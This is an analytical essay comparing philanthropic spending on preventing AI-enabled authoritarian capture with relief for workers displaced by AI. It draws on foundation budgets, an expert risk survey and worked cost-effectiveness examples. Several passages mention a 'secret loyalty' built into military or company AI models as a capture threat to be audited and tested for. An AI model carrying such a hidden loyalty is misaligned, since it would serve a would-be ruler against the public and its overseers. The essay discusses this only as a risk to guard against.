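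Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the "distraction argument" step by step. It begins with four supposed effects of talk about extinction:

1. It creates hype, which attracts investment in AI.
2. Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
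4. Politicians write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The argument then holds that talk about extinction, if it has these effects, distracts people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find both parts largely unsupported. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that executives already had plenty of influence. As for politicians, in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks.

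For wider trends, Swoboda and colleagues use 2023 figures on Google searches and grants to AI ethics organisations. Interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and funders were still supporting these organisations. That counts against a sudden collapse in support, but foundations often take many months to change what they fund, and fear of extinction had become a major news story only that spring. Work on present harms might also have received more money without that fear. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and so has a side in this debate.

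Some people think concern about one AI danger usually increases concern about others (*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, LessWrong). If so, campaigners against capture might do well to start with jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations and know what persuades people, but they also have an interest in showing that better messages work. Talking about job losses also has a drawback, since people who read that AI replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy.

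### Where the money goes now

Very little money goes specifically to preventing AI-enabled capture. 80,000 Hours said that more money was available privately, beyond the $4 million public grant round of 2025. It counted a few dozen people working on the problem, only some of them full time. The field has probably grown since then, because Coefficient has been inviting applications, but outsiders can't easily check by how much.

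Far more money goes to defending democracy in general. The Ford Foundation expects to make about $700 million in grants in 2027 under a new strategy to fight autocracy (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*). Foundations' funding for democracy roughly tripled between 2016 and 2020 (Associated Press, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more weight behind democracy*). George Soros's Open Society Foundations pledged $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States, including $20 million for immediate use on work such as litigation and tracking government corruption (Associated Press, 2026, *George Soros' foundations pledge $300M for US democracy amid attacks on nonprofits*).

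Neither the Ford Foundation nor Open Society treats economic hardship and authoritarianism as rival causes. Ford's leaders think autocracy and inequality reinforce each other. Laleh Ispahani of Open Society says people too often handle economic well-being and civil rights separately.

Donors from the AI industry have begun to spend on a similar scale. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its programme includes medical research, AI's effects on jobs, and "AI resilience", which covers safer models, protection for young users and defence against biological threats. As described, the programme does not include work on authoritarian capture. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the foundation announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits to explore how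 AI could help with community services, the arts and local journalism.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $14 million towards the research group OpenResearch's $60 million study of cash payments, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). For three years, about 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month and about 2,000 others received $50. The larger payments helped people buy essentials and gave them more choice about work and housing, but did not solve problems such as chronic illness.

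Public spending on workers displaced by AI is hard to total because governments rarely count them separately from other people who lose their jobs. For a sense of scale, Congress provided about $1.4 billion for the main federal programmes for dislocated workers in 2024. Unemployment benefits cost tens of billions more.

| Source of money | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Grant round known to 80,000 Hours in 2025 | $4 million | AI-enabled power concentration |
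| OpenResearch study | $60 million in total | Testing cash payments |
| Open Society Foundations | $300 million over five years | American democratic rights and economic security |
| Ford Foundation | About $700 million in 2027 | Seven programmes, including democratic governance and inclusive economies |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in 2026 | Health, jobs, communities and AI resilience |
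| US programmes for dislocated workers | About $1.4 billion in 2024 | Retraining and job search after layoffs |

An extra $10 million would more than triple the grant round but add only 0.7 per cent to the federal programmes. Whether this makes preventing capture a better use of the money depends partly on whether Ford's work already helps to prevent it. Independent courts and honest elections protect a country against backsliding, with or without AI. They do much less against a secret loyalty in a military AI system, because constitutional lawyers would not know how to find it.

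In a similar debate about superintelligence, some critics argue that people can prevent an AI catastrophe by tackling familiar human failings such as recklessness and greed, so research on extreme scenarios is hardly necessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that somebody may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Similarly, a small amount of research on AI-enabled coups could help Ford decide which institutions to strengthen. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) comes closest to combining the two fields, with $10 million in exploratory grants on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, some of them to organisations that study how governments use technology.

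### Who is choosing between what?

A private foundation cannot replace social insurance. Goldman forecasts 15 million displaced Americans over ten years, or an average of 1.5 million a year. Giving each of them $5,000 would cost $7.5 billion a year, and Ford's entire $700 million would reach fewer than one in ten. A foundation can do more for workers by testing a programme that a government might then adopt, as OpenResearch tried to do with cash payments.

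Governments can pay for relief, and many of the measures they could take against capture are cheap. A law specifying whose orders military AI must follow costs almost nothing compared with wage insurance. Passing it does take legislators' time and political effort, and the two causes may compete mainly for these. A president may not want to pay for checks on his own power, so money from outside the government is especially valuable for that work.

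Private funding has its own weaknesses. The Trump administration has tried to influence non-profits by withholding funds and threatening investigations, so a foundation that opposes a would-be ruler may become a target. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from a 26 per cent stake in a company whose leaders are among those who could use AI to seize power. It could fund worker retraining without much conflict of interest, but auditors who depended on its grants might hesitate to accuse OpenAI of building a secret loyalty into its models.

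The two causes need researchers with different skills. A labour economist cannot easily switch to inspecting a model's inner workings, and few people who can inspect models would otherwise be designing retraining courses. Technical work on capture therefore takes people mainly from other AI safety research, such as work on AI takeover. Because people with these skills are scarce, a funder who suddenly had $10 million for this work might have to wait for people able to use it, even if the problem justified the spending.

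### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to rank the two kinds of harm on one scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

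The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

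On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and 11 per cent with pragmatic mitigations, the same as they gave inequality and unemployment with those mitigations. Under business as usual, power centralisation was one of the five most severe risks, but inequality and unemployment was not. Power centralisation was among the top three concerns of 23.5 per cent of the experts, second to weapons and cyberattacks.

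It would be a mistake to conclude that the two dangers are equally bad once governments make an effort. The scale counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which two million workers would reach by losing just over $50,000 each. But it put an "authoritarian takeover" one level lower, as severe, unless the damage to democracy was global or the regime was locked in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this kind of mismatch and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of one million.

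The categories also overlap. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, much of which also falls under "Inequality and unemployment". An expert could therefore rate power centralisation highly while thinking about billionaires rather than coups, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of authoritarian capture.

Experts on a risk may also be unusually worried about it, and in long-range forecasting they tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A funder would most want to know what each extra dollar could achieve, which the study did not cover. The fall from 18 to 11 per cent does not establish that power centralisation is tractable, because the experts had no common idea of which measures the second scenario included or what they would cost.

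Its findings on responsibility are perhaps more useful. For nearly all the risks, the experts considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for acting. This arrangement is familiar for most dangers but more troubling for capture, because the developer or government expected to prevent it might be the one attempting it.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

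A funder might do better to ask what kind of response each danger needs. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts situations this way, by their urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

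| Urgency | Potential consequences | Recommended response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Contain the harm quickly | Fraud with cloned voices |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene | Military AI that might have a secret loyalty |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Monitor over the long term and adjust early | Job displacement |
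| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine management and periodic review | A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours |

The job displacement example follows the conference's assessment, which describes current harm from changes in employment and education as limited but accumulating. The assessment cites a Bank of Korea finding that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, though the bank could not isolate AI's effect. The recommended response includes tracking different groups of workers and adjusting training and support as evidence comes in.

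The military example applies the same reasoning to a case the conference left out. The conference's five areas of risk do not include the capture of a state, and it excludes military uses of AI. A government could therefore follow the framework without ever considering whether its own leader might misuse AI.

The framework's great advantage is that a legislature can test military AI before buying it and monitor the job market at the same time. But it doesn't show how to divide a limited sum between them, and it has no numerical thresholds for urgency. Two people who disagree about how much time is left to prevent capture would put capture in different rows.

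### What could $10 million buy?

A funder dividing a limited sum between the two causes needs a common unit. One candidate is a "good year", a year of life that goes well for one person. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a funder spends $10 million to give 2,000 displaced workers $5,000 each, which equals five months of the larger payments in the OpenResearch study. If the money is worth half a good year to each worker, the total benefit is 1,000 good years.

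Suppose also that capture would cost each person in a country of 300 million a tenth of a good year annually, and that the regime would last 30 years. The total loss would be

300 million × 0.1 × 30 = 900 million good years.

Spending the $10 million on prevention would then do as much good as relief if it reduced the chance of capture by

1,000 ÷ 900 million ≈ 1.1 in a million.

Nobody can tell from experience whether a project has cut a risk by one in a million or one in a billion, so that target is hard to check even though it sounds very easy to meet. If the reduction were one in a billion, prevention would be worth less than one good year, and relief would be more than 1,000 times better.

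The comparison is easier to think about at a much larger scale. Suppose a funder spent $10 billion over a decade on 1,000 projects of this size. Spending the same amount on relief would provide a million good years. If the chance of capture is 1 per cent, the projects would have to remove about a ninth of that risk to do as well, which a serious programme of audits, laws and independent oversight might plausibly achieve. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, removing all of it would save 900,000 good years, slightly fewer than relief would provide.

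Someone who gives capture a low probability therefore cannot justify very large spending by its severity alone. The first $10 million might still be worthwhile, because it would pay for the most promising projects in a field that has hardly begun.

### Projects that fail or backfire

Doubts about tractability can reverse the result even if capture is fairly likely. Suppose a successful project cuts the chance of capture by ten in a million, which saves an expected 9,000 good years. Suppose also that a project that backfires, perhaps by giving a plotter ideas or a regulator too much power, raises the chance by the same amount, and that any other project has no effect.

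| Use of $10 million | Chance of success | Chance of backfiring | Expected good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | – | – | 1,000 |
| Prevention | 50% | 0% | 4,500 |
| Prevention | 10% | 0% | 900 |
| Prevention | 30% | 10% | 1,800 |
| Prevention | 30% | 20% | 900 |
| Prevention | 30% | 40% | −900 |

A project with a 30 per cent chance of success comfortably beats relief if its chance of backfiring is 10 per cent, but loses if that chance is 20 per cent. This supports 80,000 Hours' preference for work that is hard to misuse, and helps explain why it wants people to have good judgement, or an adviser who does, before they take up this work.

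Relief can also fail. The estimate that $5,000 buys half a good year is too high for someone who would soon have found another job anyway, though it may be too low if the money keeps a family in its home.

### Counting people who are not yet born

The example assumes capture lasts 30 years. A regime with a constant 2 per cent chance of ending each year would last 50 years on average, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance would last 1,000. If there is a 90 per cent chance of the first rate and a 10 per cent chance of the second, the average is 145 years (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000). At that average, someone who counts every future victim fully would put the loss at about 4.4 billion good years, and prevention would have to cut the risk by only 0.23 in a million.

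That makes prevention look almost five times better than with a 30-year regime. The difference is large, but reasonable estimates of what $10 million can achieve vary by much more. The case for prevention also doesn't depend on concern for the distant future. A funder who gives no weight to anyone born after the capture can still favour prevention, because most victims during the first 30 years would be people alive today.

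If someone expects the regime to last a million years, the loss becomes 30 trillion good years, and prevention breaks even at one chance in 30 billion. By that reasoning, almost any project with a tiny chance of helping would beat feeding the hungry, which many people take as a sign that the reasoning is wrong. A longer regime also makes backfiring worse in the same proportion, so assuming one cannot justify a project that is more likely to cause capture than to prevent it.

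How bad each year would be is just as open to dispute. Under a ruler who kept people rich and mostly left them alone, the loss might be a hundredth of a good year, and prevention would have to cut the risk by 11 in a million. Under a reign of terror, the loss might be half a good year, and the required cut would be about 0.2 in a million.

### Comparing the best options

The example may also understate the good that funding for present harms could do, because sending cheques may not be the best way to help displaced workers. Suppose a $10 million campaign had a 1 per cent chance of persuading a government to spend $10 billion on equally effective relief. Its expected value would be 10,000 good years, before subtracting what taxpayers gave up. Prevention would then have to cut the risk by about 11 in a million to match it.

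But campaigns against capture can have the same kind of leverage. A charity might spend $10 million on lawyers and researchers who persuade a legislature to put a better clause in every military AI contract. Comparing the best campaign for one cause with an ordinary project for the other would be misleading.

A donor free to work anywhere should also consider causes other than these two. If a health charity in a poor country could provide 50,000 good years for $10 million, it would do 50 times as much good as the cash payments. To do more good than the charity, prevention would have to cut the risk by at least 56 in a million. Some donors don't have this choice, because their rules restrict them to one country or they owe compensation to particular workers.

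Relief may also slightly reduce the risk of capture, if it makes people less willing to vote for a would-be dictator. Even a reduction of one in ten million would add 90 good years to the 1,000. That is too small to change most comparisons, but it is a reason to prefer forms of relief that also give workers some lasting influence, such as stronger unions.

### Splitting a budget

A funder can split its money between the two causes. The best projects in a small field usually get money first, so each further grant tends to achieve less. Suppose the first $10 million spent on prevention cuts the chance of capture by four in a million, and each further $10 million achieves half as much as the one before. Relief still provides 1,000 good years for every $10 million, because there are far more displaced workers than the funder can reach.

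| Share of the budget | Good years from prevention | Good years from relief |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| Second $10 million | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Third $10 million | 900 | 1,000 |
| Fourth $10 million | 450 | 1,000 |
| Fifth $10 million | 225 | 1,000 |

The best way to divide $50 million is to spend $20 million on prevention and $30 million on relief, which would provide 8,400 good years. Spending everything on prevention would provide about 7,000, and spending everything on relief would provide 5,000. The funder would also have to find out what others were doing, since another foundation might already have paid for the first two prevention projects.

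If prevention were a tenth as effective at every step, even its first $10 million would be worth only 360 good years, and the whole budget should go to relief. If it were ten times as effective, even its fifth $10 million would be worth 2,250 good years, and the whole budget should go to prevention.
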